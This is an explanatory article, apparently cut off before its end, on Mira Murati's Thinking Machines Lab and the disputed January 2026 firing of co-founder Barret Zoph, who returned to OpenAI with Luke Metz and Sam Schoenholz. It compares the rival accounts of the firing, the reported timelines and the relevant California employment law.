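# The January 2026 return of Barret Zoph and Luke Metz from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI

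## Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI and the people involved

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched it in February 2025 with five co-founders. In January 2026 two of them, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, as did Sam Schoenholz, one of the company's early researchers. The two companies gave different accounts of how Zoph came to leave, and the dispute drew more attention than most staff changes do, partly because investors had valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion before it had a product to sell.

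### Murati at OpenAI

Murati grew up in Albania and trained as a mechanical engineer. According to Smith's *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame* (2025), she worked on Tesla's Model X and then at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality start-up, before joining OpenAI in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Murati rose as it turned towards products. She became a senior vice president in 2020 and chief technology officer in 2022. In that job she led the teams behind ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E, the programming model Codex and the video generator Sora.

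In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and put Murati in his place. Three days later, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Altman was back within the week, and Murati returned to her old job for another ten months.

Murati resigned on 25 September 2024, telling colleagues that she needed room for her "own exploration". The same day, Altman announced that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph were also leaving. He told employees in a note that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, Associated Press). He acknowledged that such an abrupt change was not natural. OpenAI had already lost other senior people that year, including co-founders Ilya Sutskever, who left in May and started his own company, and John Schulman, who left in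 August for the rival laboratory Anthropic. Nick Wingfield of The Information wrote that week that most of the reasons staff gave for the turnover amounted to the work being a slog.

Murati and Zoph were running a company together within five months, but that doesn't show they had planned it in September. Altman's word "independently" may well have been accurate.

### Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz

Zoph began in machine translation and then spent about six years at Google, in the Google Brain research group. He became known there for neural architecture search. Engineers normally choose how many layers a neural network has and how the layers connect. Zoph and his colleague Quoc Le instead trained one network to propose designs for another. They built and tested each proposal and rewarded the first network when a design did well, so that its later proposals improved.

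His other large project at Google was on sparse models, which send each piece of text through only part of the network. This lets a model have far more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) without a matching increase in computation. On his homepage, *Barret Zoph* (2023), he describes a 2021 system he built with William Fedus and Noam Shazeer as the first language model with a trillion parameters. Zoph had also worked with Schoenholz some eight years before Thinking Machines Lab existed. The same page lists a 2017 paper they wrote with two others on why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network.

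At OpenAI, Zoph became vice president of research for post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. A raw model has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because plenty of text consists of quizzes. To make it answer instead, researchers first train it on many examples of a question followed by a good answer. Then they have it write several answers to new questions, score them, and adjust the model towards the ones that scored well.

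Similar methods train a model to use a search engine or refuse a dangerous request. Zoph's team worked on alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search "and more", according to a biography published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Post-training turns a laboratory's research into products people will pay for, so whoever runs it is involved in both the research and the products.

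Metz worked at OpenAI for about two years, first on ChatGPT and later on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He left in the autumn of 2024, shortly after Zoph. McKay reported his exit in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*, along with the news that Fedus, Zoph's co-author from Google, was taking over Zoph's old post. These people had known one another's work for years.

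### The founding of the company

Murati was talking to investors within a month of leaving OpenAI. People close to her saw no clear product plan at that stage, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, Veeravalli's (2026) profile of the company for Contrary Research. But she did appeal to researchers. One former OpenAI employee explained at the time why colleagues might follow her: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

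Thinking Machines Lab announced its plans on 18 February 2025. In its launch post, the company complained that knowledge of how the best AI systems are trained was concentrated in a few laboratories, and promised systems that would be "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable". Murati set it up as a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to profit.

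Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees at the launch, at least seven of them from OpenAI. Veeravalli says 20 out of roughly 30 came from OpenAI. Goldman's OpenAI figure is a minimum, so the two are consistent, but Veeravalli's better shows how heavily Murati had recruited from her former employer. Other employees came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French company Mistral.

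Six people count as co-founders. The titles below follow the list kept by one of the company's investors, Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*.

| Co-founder | Post at Thinking Machines Lab | Before that |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Chief technology officer, OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Co-founder of OpenAI, then about five months at Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Vice president of research (post-training), OpenAI |
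| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | Vice president of research (safety), OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | More than a decade at Meta; technical staff, OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | Technical staff, OpenAI |

Schoenholz was not a co-founder. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, place Schoenholz in the "founding team", the wider group of researchers and engineers who joined at the start. News reports sometimes confuse co-founders with the founding team, so readers may see "three co-founders" leaving for OpenAI when the number was two.

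### Two billion dollars before a product

Murati raised about $2 billion in the seed round for Thinking Machines Lab. A seed round is a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors, and it usually pays for a small team to test whether an idea works. When plans for the round became public in April 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that it could be the largest seed round in the technology industry's history. The nearest comparison it gave was the $1 billion that Sutskever had raised for his start-up, Safe Superintelligence.

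Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 valuation is given as both $10 billion and $12 billion because the first figure excludes the $2 billion it raised and the second includes it. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited people familiar with the deal for the $10 billion figure, "before the investment". The company gave the $12 billion figure when it announced the round in July. On those terms, the new investors together got about a sixth of the company.

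The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*, a reprint of a Reuters report, lists the other investors as the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the venture firm Accel, the business software company ServiceNow, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. The government of Albania invested $10 million. Murati kept control through a board vote that outweighs all the others combined.

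When these investors bought in, the company had no revenue and nothing on sale. They pointed to the team's record, which VentureBeat summarised as experience with ChatGPT, PyTorch (software that much of the industry uses to build neural networks) and several standard training methods. The company had around 50 employees that summer, so its valuation came to roughly $240 million per employee. That figure is crude, but it explains why the departure of two or three people could worry investors in a way that it would not at a company with factories or many customers.

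In the summer of 2025, Meta made very large offers to some of Thinking Machines' staff, who all declined. Two people who saw a message from Murati to her employees told The Information that she shared a flattering news story about this but warned them not to gloat, since they had not yet built a product. But Tulloch left for Meta in October, and the other five co-founders were still at the company at the end of the year. In November it hired Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of PyTorch, from Meta. By then it was in talks to raise more money at a valuation of about $50 billion.

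### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, on 1 October 2025. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of data to suit a particular task. It uses many of the same techniques as post-training, which OpenAI does to make a model useful to everybody. The main difference is that customers do the fine-tuning themselves, to make a model do a single job well.

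One of the first customers was the Rotskoff Lab, a Stanford University research group that wanted a model able to reason about chemistry. Chemists name compounds by strict rules, so anyone who knows the rules can work out from a compound's name which atoms it contains. For instance, propan-2-ol has the formula C3H8O. The lab started with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. This starting model converted names into formulas correctly 15% of the time.

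To retrain a model of that size, even with its parameters, the lab would have had to rent a cluster of specialised chips, split the model across them and write software to keep them synchronised. Veeravalli says such jobs often crashed partway through and lost data. With Tinker, a customer writes an ordinary Python program and sends instructions over the internet to Thinking Machines Lab's machines, which do the heavy computing.

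The Stanford group used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The customer's program sends a batch of compound names, and a Tinker function called "sample" returns the model's attempts at the formulas. The program scores each attempt against the right answer. A second function, "forward_backward", calculates how to change the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After the parameters are updated, the process repeats with new names. Tinker leaves the original 70 billion parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, a technique known as LoRA. This lets several customers' jobs share the same hardware, which keeps the cost down.

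By the end, the model's accuracy had risen from 15% to 50%. It still got half its formulas wrong, which makes it no use to a working chemist, so the result matters more as a demonstration of the service than as chemistry. The researchers told VentureBeat that a gain like this had previously required major computing support. Groups at Princeton, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were also early users.

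These customers were experts, and Tinker suited them because it let them control the training method. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has no position at Thinking Machines Lab, estimated that users kept about 90% of the control over their algorithms and avoided about 90% of the trouble with infrastructure. But the design also limited the market. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* points out that users still need a good deal of expertise in machine learning.

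Tinker was free at first, with a waiting list. The company opened it to everyone on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model and the largest on offer, according to Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, *Tinker*. The service offered models from other companies, including Kimi from China's Moonshot AI, Llama from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab had published research on training methods but had not released a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained from scratch on which many products can be built. Tinker was still its only product at the start of 2026.

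### Fidji Simo

By this time, OpenAI ran research and products separately. Mark Chen headed research, and Fidji Simo ran products as CEO of Applications. Altman remained chief executive of the whole company. Simo, who had not been one of Murati's colleagues in the years described above, would announce the return of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

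## The announcements of 14 January 2026 and the resignations that followed

On 14 January 2026, just under eleven months after Thinking Machines Lab launched, Murati announced that Zoph had left the company. Within the hour, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. All three had worked at OpenAI before, and Zoph had left less than sixteen months earlier.

The strongest evidence for that day is two short posts on the social network X, one by Murati and one by Simo, both under their own names. Most of what outsiders know about events inside Thinking Machines Lab comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Kahn and Goldman approached Zoph and both companies that week, but none answered on the record.

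### The all-hands meeting

Murati held an all-staff meeting on the Wednesday. Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that she said there that she had fired Zoph. She gave reasons, which Zoph later disputed in a statement to the Wall Street Journal.

While employees were still in the meeting about the first departure, Metz and Schoenholz wrote in the company's Slack that they were quitting too. They posted separately, according to the same person. The resignations reportedly caught Murati off guard, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

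The Decoder was summarising The Information's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. Alex Heath had his own sources, and he described a "tense all-hands meeting" about Zoph's departure in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, the 15 January issue of his newsletter, Sources. That supports the account of the meeting, but the account of the Slack posts still relies on a single unnamed person. The story is probably right, because other employees could have seen the posts, which would make them risky to invent, and Simo named both Metz and Schoenholz as new hires the same day.

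Metz and Schoenholz resigned, but Murati fired Zoph, according to what both she and Simo told their employees. Headlines about "defections" blur this difference. The companies disagree about why she fired him and about how close he already was to leaving.

### Murati's post

In a brief announcement on X, Murati wrote, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," and named Soumith Chintala the new chief technology officer. She called Chintala "a brilliant and seasoned leader" who had contributed to the field for over a decade and had been a major contributor to the team. He had joined the company in November. Madhyamam's *Mira Murati loses three co-founders to OpenAI, Soumith Chintala named CTO* lists his earlier position there as member of technical staff, so Murati promoted him to the top technical job after about two months.

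Nearly all of the post is about Chintala. It includes no reason for Zoph's departure, no thanks to him, and no mention of Metz or Schoenholz. The phrase "parted ways" is vague, and companies often use it when they would rather not discuss who ended the arrangement. If The Information's source is right, Murati had been much blunter with her staff.

Murati's post announced only Zoph's exit, and it is uncertain whether she published it before, during or after the meeting. If the meeting came first, she knew that Metz and Schoenholz had also resigned and chose not to mention them. If she posted before or during the meeting, she may not have known that anyone else was leaving. The first order seems more likely to me, because companies usually tell employees this kind of news before they tell the public. Even then, she may have left the other two out to let them announce their own plans, rather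 than to play down the damage.

 Either way, the public first heard about Metz and Schoenholz from OpenAI.

### Simo's post

Simo posted 58 minutes after Murati, according to *OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati’s $12B startup loses co-founders* (Çıtak, 2026). She welcomed Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz "back to OpenAI" and added, "This has been in the works for several weeks". Schoenholz's LinkedIn profile still listed Thinking Machines Lab as his employer at the time. Several of the company's investors told The Information that they had not expected the departures.

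She also set out the reporting lines: "Barret will report to me; Luke and Sam will report into Barret." Metz, who had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Zoph, would now work under him. All three would be on the product side of OpenAI, although Zoph had previously worked there in research. Kahn and Goldman noted that none of them would report to Mark Chen, the head of research. Simo gave no job titles and said only that news of the three's focus would follow "soon".

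Her remark about "several weeks" matters more than the rest of the post because it bears on whether OpenAI hired three people after a sudden rupture or had been recruiting them all along. Taken at face value, it means the process began around December. It does not establish who approached whom, or whether anyone had accepted an offer before 14 January. The Information paraphrased Simo as saying that OpenAI had been in talks with all three for weeks. That is a natural reading, but her wording is less specific, and the talks with each person may have reached different stages.

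Simo had an interest in making the claim, since hiring someone OpenAI already wanted sounds better than hiring someone a competitor had just dismissed. But some earlier contact is very likely, because a large company could hardly recruit three senior people and settle their reporting lines in the hours after a firing. Simo also repeated the claim that day in a memo to OpenAI staff, which Heath saw.

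If Simo was right about all three, Metz and Schoenholz had been considering OpenAI for weeks before they resigned on Slack, and Zoph's firing mainly affected when and how they left. They may well have been angry, and quitting in the middle of a meeting about his dismissal could easily be taken for a protest.

### The date of the announcements

Both announcements came on Wednesday in the United States, though Simo's can appear with Thursday's date because of time zones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) covers both posts and is time-stamped 1:32 a.m. UTC on 15 January, or 5:32 p.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco.

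Çıtak's article reproduces Murati's post with the date 14 January and Simo's with the date 15 January. If those dates are also in UTC, Murati posted before midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in San Francisco, and Simo posted after it. Murati would then have posted between about 3 and 4 p.m. San Francisco time, and Simo between 4 and 5 p.m.

Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) says Zoph announced his own return, but the announcement it describes is Simo's. It also says she promised details in the coming months, although she wrote "soon".

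### The departures on Thursday

By Thursday 15 January, at least a couple of others had resigned after the all-hands meeting and OpenAI was talking to more employees, according to Heath's sources. Heath warned that the talks were fluid and that nobody could yet tell how many would leave.

On Friday morning, Kahn and Goldman named two researchers from Thursday's reports, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell. They wrote that Guy was going to OpenAI but gave no destination for O'Connell. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI, which fits these names if O'Connell was the one who went elsewhere or had not yet settled on a job.

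| Date in January 2026 | Person | Position at Thinking Machines Lab | Destination | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | OpenAI | Posts by Murati and Simo |
| Wednesday 14 | Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI | Simo's post |
| Wednesday 14 | Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | OpenAI | Simo's post |
| Thursday 15 | Lia Guy | Researcher | OpenAI | Press reports, via Kahn and Goldman |
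| Thursday 15 | Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Not named | Press reports, via Kahn and Goldman |

The news about Guy and O'Connell came out on Thursday, but either of them could have resigned on Wednesday evening, since Heath's sources linked the further resignations to the meeting.

Thinking Machines Lab had around 50 employees the previous summer, so when five people left in two days, it may have lost about a tenth of its staff, or less if it had grown since. The first three were senior, which made the loss more serious than the number suggests.

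Heath compared the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. He acknowledged that the stakes were lower this time. The comparison is fairly loose in other ways too. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave to reverse a firing, and stayed once they succeeded. At Thinking Machines Lab, a small group left, and most of them followed Zoph, whom Murati had fired, to OpenAI.

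### How many co-founders left

Murati lost two co-founders that Wednesday, Zoph and Metz, but Çıtak counted Schoenholz as a third, and Madhyamam used "three co-founders" in its headline. The article's first line has "three of its founding members", which is defensible.

Tulloch had already gone, so after Zoph and Metz left, three of the original six founders remained: Murati, Schulman and Weng. Wrongly listing Schoenholz as a founder makes the day look worse, because a reader might conclude that half of the founders left in one afternoon.

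Neowin made the opposite mistake by describing Schulman as the only key founder still at the company. It apparently overlooked Weng, who stayed for another six months, and didn't count Murati because she was chief executive. When Weng announced her departure in late July, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counted her as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, after Tulloch, Zoph and Metz.

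## Two accounts of why Zoph was fired

Unnamed people gave reporters several versions of what Murati told her employees about why she fired Zoph. Simo defended Zoph the same day in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Zoph responded the following week in a statement to the Wall Street Journal.

The reason for Zoph's firing was still disputed in late August 2026. *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, listed at least four accounts, none of which all the parties accept. The first two are both versions of the case against Zoph, so the accounts do not each represent a separate side.

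### The reported reasons in the first week

The technology reporter Kylie Robison first reported the firing on X, according to Gairola's *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati* (2026). Robison wrote that Thinking Machines Lab had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct" and that Murati had announced it at an all-hands meeting that day. Robison posted before Murati did, which supports the view that Murati told her staff before she posted publicly.

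Kahn and Goldman found the same phrase in a report by Core Memory, a technology publication, and The Information got it from a person with knowledge of the situation. Some of these reports may share a source. The phrase is very broad, and Robison's post did not specify what Zoph had supposedly done.

Other reporters soon had more specific versions. The table sets out how the reason changed from one report to the next.

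| Date in January 2026 | Outlet | Reported reason | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | Kylie Robison, on X | "Unethical conduct" | Two unnamed people |
| Wednesday 14 | WIRED | Sharing confidential information with competitors | One unnamed person close to Thinking Machines Lab |
| Thursday 15 | The Information, newsletter | "Unethical conduct" | One unnamed person |
| Later that week | The Information, article | Poor performance and speaking with competitors | One unnamed person |
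| By Saturday 17 | WIRED and others | Misconduct probably connected to a workplace relationship | WIRED's reporting, as 机器之心 relays it |
| The following week | Wall Street Journal | Problems with performance and conduct | An internal statement by Murati, as the Journal described it |

WIRED said it could not verify the allegation about confidential information with Zoph, who had not responded to its request for comment. He later told the Journal that the company had never cited unethical conduct to him as a reason for firing him.

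The two versions in The Information differ in kind, because "unethical conduct" is an accusation about someone's character and poor performance is not. Speaking with competitors is not such an accusation by itself either, since many people change jobs that way. Stephanie Palazzolo signed the newsletter item and co-wrote the article, so the same reporter heard different reasons within days from people describing what Murati had told her staff.

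The versions could all be accurate. Murati may have given several reasons, and each person may have repeated the one that seemed most important. The Journal's summary, "performance and conduct", is broad enough to cover most of the others. Murati may also have worded her reasons differently at the meeting and in writing.

Readers on Wednesday night would have thought Zoph was accused of leaking secrets, but by the weekend the story was mostly about a relationship. In *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler first treated the "unethical conduct" as the alleged sharing of information, then added an update on 17 January about the new reports.

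### Thinking Machines Lab's account

The Journal published the fullest version of the company's case, relying largely on unnamed sources. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarises it. The Journal's sources said Murati discovered in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was in a relationship with a colleague who did not report to him. They said Zoph denied it at first, but he and the colleague later confirmed it.

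The outlets disagree about the colleague's seniority. The Independent calls the colleague "junior", while WIRED, according to 机器之心, reported that the colleague held a leadership role. This affects how serious the allegation is. Companies often want to know about relationships between executives and junior employees because an executive can influence a junior employee's pay and prospects without being that person's manager. The concern is weaker when both people are senior.

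The reported denial may matter more to the company's case than the relationship does. A chief executive depends on her chief technology officer for honest answers about work she can't check herself. If Zoph gave Murati a false answer when she confronted him, she had some reason to doubt what he told her afterwards, even if she considered the relationship private. WIRED reported that the co-founders' working relationships broke down over the following months, during which Zoph began approaching other companies.

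After the confrontation, Zoph took a break from work, the Journal's sources said. He returned in July as a technical contributor, with fewer responsibilities. People in that role do research or engineering directly and usually manage few people or none. Zoph seems to have kept his title, because Murati did not name a successor until January.

The sources also said that Murati had raised concerns about Zoph's productivity in the months before the firing. On Monday 12 January, she met with Schoenholz, Zoph and Metz at Schoenholz's request, according to *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. The three men had become unhappy with the company's direction. In the Journal's account, Zoph and two others argued that Zoph should have more power to make decisions, and Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job.

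If only those four people were in the room, whoever described the exchange to the Journal either took part in it or heard about it from someone who did, so the choice of details may reflect one side's view. But the Journal's version explains why Murati would have found the request so hard to accept. She had doubted Zoph's work for months when he came to her with two colleagues to ask for more authority, and she fired him two days later.

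On this account, Murati had complaints about Zoph long before the week he left. She had confronted him about the relationship half a year earlier, his responsibilities had already shrunk, and she had questioned his output before he went to OpenAI. The company could therefore argue that she had good reasons to fire him whether or not he was planning to leave, and that his talks with competitors were only an additional reason.

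### Zoph's reply

Zoph told the Journal that Thinking Machines Lab fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said the company never told him the reason was performance or unethical conduct, and that "any suggestion otherwise is false and defamatory".

Zoph made these claims under his own name, while most of the detailed allegations against him came from anonymous sources. Publicly calling an accusation defamatory, as he did, also invites the other side to produce its evidence, which would be risky if he knew it had a letter or email giving the reasons for his firing.

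The statement's denial covers only the reasons the company gave Zoph for ending his employment, not what Murati may have thought of his work or said about it at other times. The complaint is still serious, because an employer that dismisses an executive for misconduct would normally tell him what he had done, if only to hear his answer. If Zoph is right, Murati told the whole staff about faults that the company had never given him as grounds for dismissal.

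Responding to the criticism of his work, Zoph did not dispute that he had moved into a contributor's job, but told the Journal that managers commonly return to such work. He said he did it for two months and took part in several projects. If those months began with his return in July, they ended around September, so he was describing a short period of technical work rather than a demotion that lasted until January.

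This explanation is plausible because his background is in research, and he may well prefer hands-on work to running a department. The head of a company may see such a move as a loss of responsibility even if the person moving sees it as a return to research.

Zoph attributed his absence in the winter to an illness and death in his family. Murati reportedly asked him why he had not been doing his job in recent months, and this absence may account for some of that time. The Journal's sources placed his earlier break before July, so the two absences were separate.

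The order of events is the strongest support for Zoph's account. The company had known about the relationship since the summer, and according to the company's side, Murati had worried about his productivity for months. Yet he was still chief technology officer on the Monday when, according to Simo, he told Murati that he might leave, and the company had fired him by Wednesday. Someone who accepts Zoph's account would say that the only new development was that he might leave.

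Siegler made a similar argument on the first day, before the reports about the relationship. He suggested that Thinking Machines Lab had responded to Zoph's leaving with "you can't quit, you're fired!", and had perhaps added an accusation of misconduct so that it could call the dismissal "for cause", meaning justified by his own behaviour. A company that loses a founder to a competitor does look better if it can say that it fired him. Siegler called this speculation. He also disclosed that GV, a venture capital firm where he had been a partner, had invested in Thinking Machines Lab after he left, and said that he had no inside knowledge of the company.

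### Simo's memo

OpenAI responded in a memo from Simo to its staff on Wednesday 14 January, the day of the firing. Bloomberg reported the memo's wording, which Kahn and Goldman reproduce, and WIRED also saw the memo. Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that "she fired him today". She mentioned the reports that Murati had fired him for "unethical reasons" and added, "We do not share these concerns."

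The memo is good evidence of OpenAI's position, because Simo wrote it and more than one outlet had access to it, but it is weaker evidence of what happened on Monday. Simo was not among those described as attending the meeting, so she probably relied on Zoph or one of the two colleagues she was hiring with him. Her version is also a little more cautious than Zoph's. She wrote that he was "considering" leaving, whereas he told the Journal that the company had learned he "would be" leaving.

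Simo's support for Zoph counts somewhat in his favour. OpenAI's managers knew his work and behaviour from his earlier time there. Simo was also about to become his direct manager, so she would have borne some of the consequences of a bad decision. If the allegations had seemed serious to her, she could have delayed his appointment while she looked into them.

Simo wrote the memo before much of the case against Zoph was public. She responds to the charge of unethical conduct, which Robison had already published, but doesn't mention poor performance in the quoted passage. Reports linking the charge to a relationship appeared later that week. Simo may have known about these matters from her talks with Zoph, but the memo doesn't show that she did.

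Simo did not tell her staff whether "We do not share these concerns" meant that OpenAI believed the allegations were false, or that it knew roughly what they were and did not think them a reason to turn Zoph away.

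## What the two accounts dispute and what the evidence shows

Zoph and Murati agree that she fired him on 14 January. They disagree about why, and the answer depends on what she knew that day, how long he had been talking to competitors, why she waited six months after confronting him about the relationship, and whether he gave competitors confidential information.

### Whether Murati knew that Zoph was leaving

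There are two main accounts of Monday 12 January. According to The Independent, the Journal reported that the meeting was "contentious" and that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz wanted Zoph to have more power to make decisions. Simo did not mention this request, but said that Zoph told Murati that day he was considering leaving. The Independent does not report him saying so.

These are probably parts of the same conversation. An executive who asks for more authority and says he is thinking of leaving is giving his boss a choice, even if he does so politely. But Simo did not say where Zoph raised the possibility of leaving, so Zoph may have told Murati separately later that day.

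Another unnamed source said that Murati did not know Zoph was going to OpenAI when she fired him. This does not contradict Simo, who claimed only that Murati knew he might leave. Zoph could have told her he might leave without naming his next employer, as most people would before signing a contract.

Zoph's claim that he "would be leaving" and Simo's that he was only considering it could both be true if he decided to leave and told Murati between Monday and Wednesday, or if she took his warning as a decision. All three statements would be true if, for example, Zoph told Murati on Monday that he might leave but didn't mention OpenAI, and she concluded that he was going and fired him on Wednesday, unaware that OpenAI was about to announce his return.

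Murati's reported surprise when Metz and Schoenholz resigned fits that sequence, because she would have expected them to leave if she had known that OpenAI was hiring all three men together. But according to The Information, she told her staff in the same meeting that she had fired Zoph partly for "speaking with competitors", so she believed he was in touch with some rival. She may have known about Meta but not OpenAI, or known that he was talking to OpenAI but not that he was about to join it.

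Murati very likely knew, then, that Zoph might leave. It is much less clear whether she knew where he was going. What she knew doesn't establish her motive either, since a chief executive can fire someone for poor work while knowing he is about to resign.

The drafts of Zoph's dismissal letter would be the most useful evidence. A draft that Murati or her lawyers started before Monday would seriously weaken his claim that the company fired him "only after" learning of his plans, while a first draft from Monday evening would support it. Metz and Schoenholz could also testify about what he said at the meeting, although they are hardly neutral because they went to OpenAI with him.

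### When the talks with rivals began

Simo's "several weeks" suggests a start in December, but the New York Times reported that Zoph had been in talks since October 2025, about eleven to fifteen weeks before the announcement.

The two dates may refer to different stages of the talks. Simo was describing the return of three people, which OpenAI could not have begun arranging until all three were involved. If Zoph had informal conversations in October and OpenAI began recruiting the group in December, Simo and the Times would both be right. Simo also had a reason to avoid saying "since October", which would have sounded like a long campaign to take a competitor's chief technology officer.

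Zoph reportedly talked to Meta too, according to an update Siegler made to his article on 17 January. This doesn't show that Zoph was negotiating a job there, because the talks could have been about either recruitment or an acquisition. Meta had hired Tulloch, another Thinking Machines Lab founder, in October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also approached Murati earlier in 2025 about buying the whole company, but those talks did not get far, according to Heath's newsletter, Sources.

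October is a plausible starting date. Zoph's time as a technical contributor had probably just ended, and WIRED reported that his relations with the other founders worsened over the autumn. His co-founder Tulloch was leaving at about the same time.

An early date would help both sides. If Zoph had been talking to rivals for three months, Murati's complaint about competitors was accurate, and she had some reason to question his commitment. But it would also make it more likely that he was planning to leave, as he says, and that she fired him before he could resign.

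OpenAI's recruiting records would settle the dates, since they should include the first message to each of the three, the dates of any interviews, and the offer letters. If Zoph signed an offer before 14 January, he had already committed to leaving when Murati fired him. If OpenAI sent the offer that afternoon, its managers acted very quickly after learning he was free, and the "several weeks" would have involved little more than conversations. Meta would have similar records of any contact with Zoph about a job.

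### The six months before the firing

Zoph was back from his break in July, so Murati probably confronted him about the relationship in June or July, six or seven months before she fired him.

Sceptics infer that the relationship was a pretext, arguing that Murati would have fired Zoph at the time if it, or his reported denial of it, had been serious enough to end his job. This argument is reasonable, and it is a little stronger because Zoph reportedly returned with fewer responsibilities. The company had apparently already dealt with the matter in some way, so it would need something new to justify going further.

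The reply is that later problems prompted the decision, and that the events of the summer mattered mainly because they had damaged Murati's trust in Zoph. The Journal's sources did say that she had worried about his productivity in recent months, and any talks with competitors came later too. This reply is coherent, but it means the sceptics are partly right, because on this account the relationship that took up much of the press coverage wasn't what led her to fire him in January.

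Murati may also have had practical reasons to wait. She was trying to raise money, and sources close to the company told Heath that she had been struggling to do so for a couple of months. Losing a second co-founder soon after Tulloch would not have helped. Chintala, whom she chose to replace Zoph as chief technology officer, only joined in November. If Murati had lost confidence in Zoph by September, she might well have kept him until she had someone else for the job. Nobody has reported that she reasoned this way, but the possibility weakens the delay as evidence of a pretext.

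Still, none of this explains why Murati fired Zoph that Wednesday. Most likely, she had been unhappy with him for some time and Monday's conversation prompted her to act. Zoph would then be right that she fired him after learning he might leave, though she could also be right that she had other reasons.

California law did not necessarily require her to have a good reason. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, employment with no fixed term is "at will", meaning either side can end it. An employer can dismiss someone for a bad reason or none, but not for an illegal one, such as the employee's race or refusal to break the law. It must also keep any promise it has made about dismissal.

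Executives' contracts fairly often promise benefits such as severance pay or extra shares if the company fires the executive without "cause", as defined in the contract. Zoph's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reason for his dismissal cost him money.

If Thinking Machines had promised to fire Zoph only for good cause, his complaint that it never cited misconduct to him would matter legally. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), which involved an executive fired over allegations of sexual harassment, the California Supreme Court held that a jury in such a case should decide whether the employer reasonably and honestly believed the misconduct had happened, not whether it actually had. The employer must have reached that belief after a proper investigation in which the employee heard the accusation and could answer it. Without such a promise, the company had no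 general duty to give Zoph a hearing, and the lack of a hearing would mostly matter to his reputation.

Zoph's personnel file could show whether the later problems were real. If Murati had written to him in October or November about missed work, the company's reply to the sceptics would be much more credible. Zoph's version would be much more credible if the file contained nothing critical until that Monday, although a company less than a year old may just have kept poor records. Zoph can see the file without suing, because Section 1198.5 of the Labor Code gives former employees the right to a copy of their employer's records of their performance.

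### The confidentiality allegation

The allegation that Zoph shared confidential information with competitors first appeared in WIRED's report, which attributed it to a single unnamed source close to one side of the dispute. WIRED could not verify the claim.

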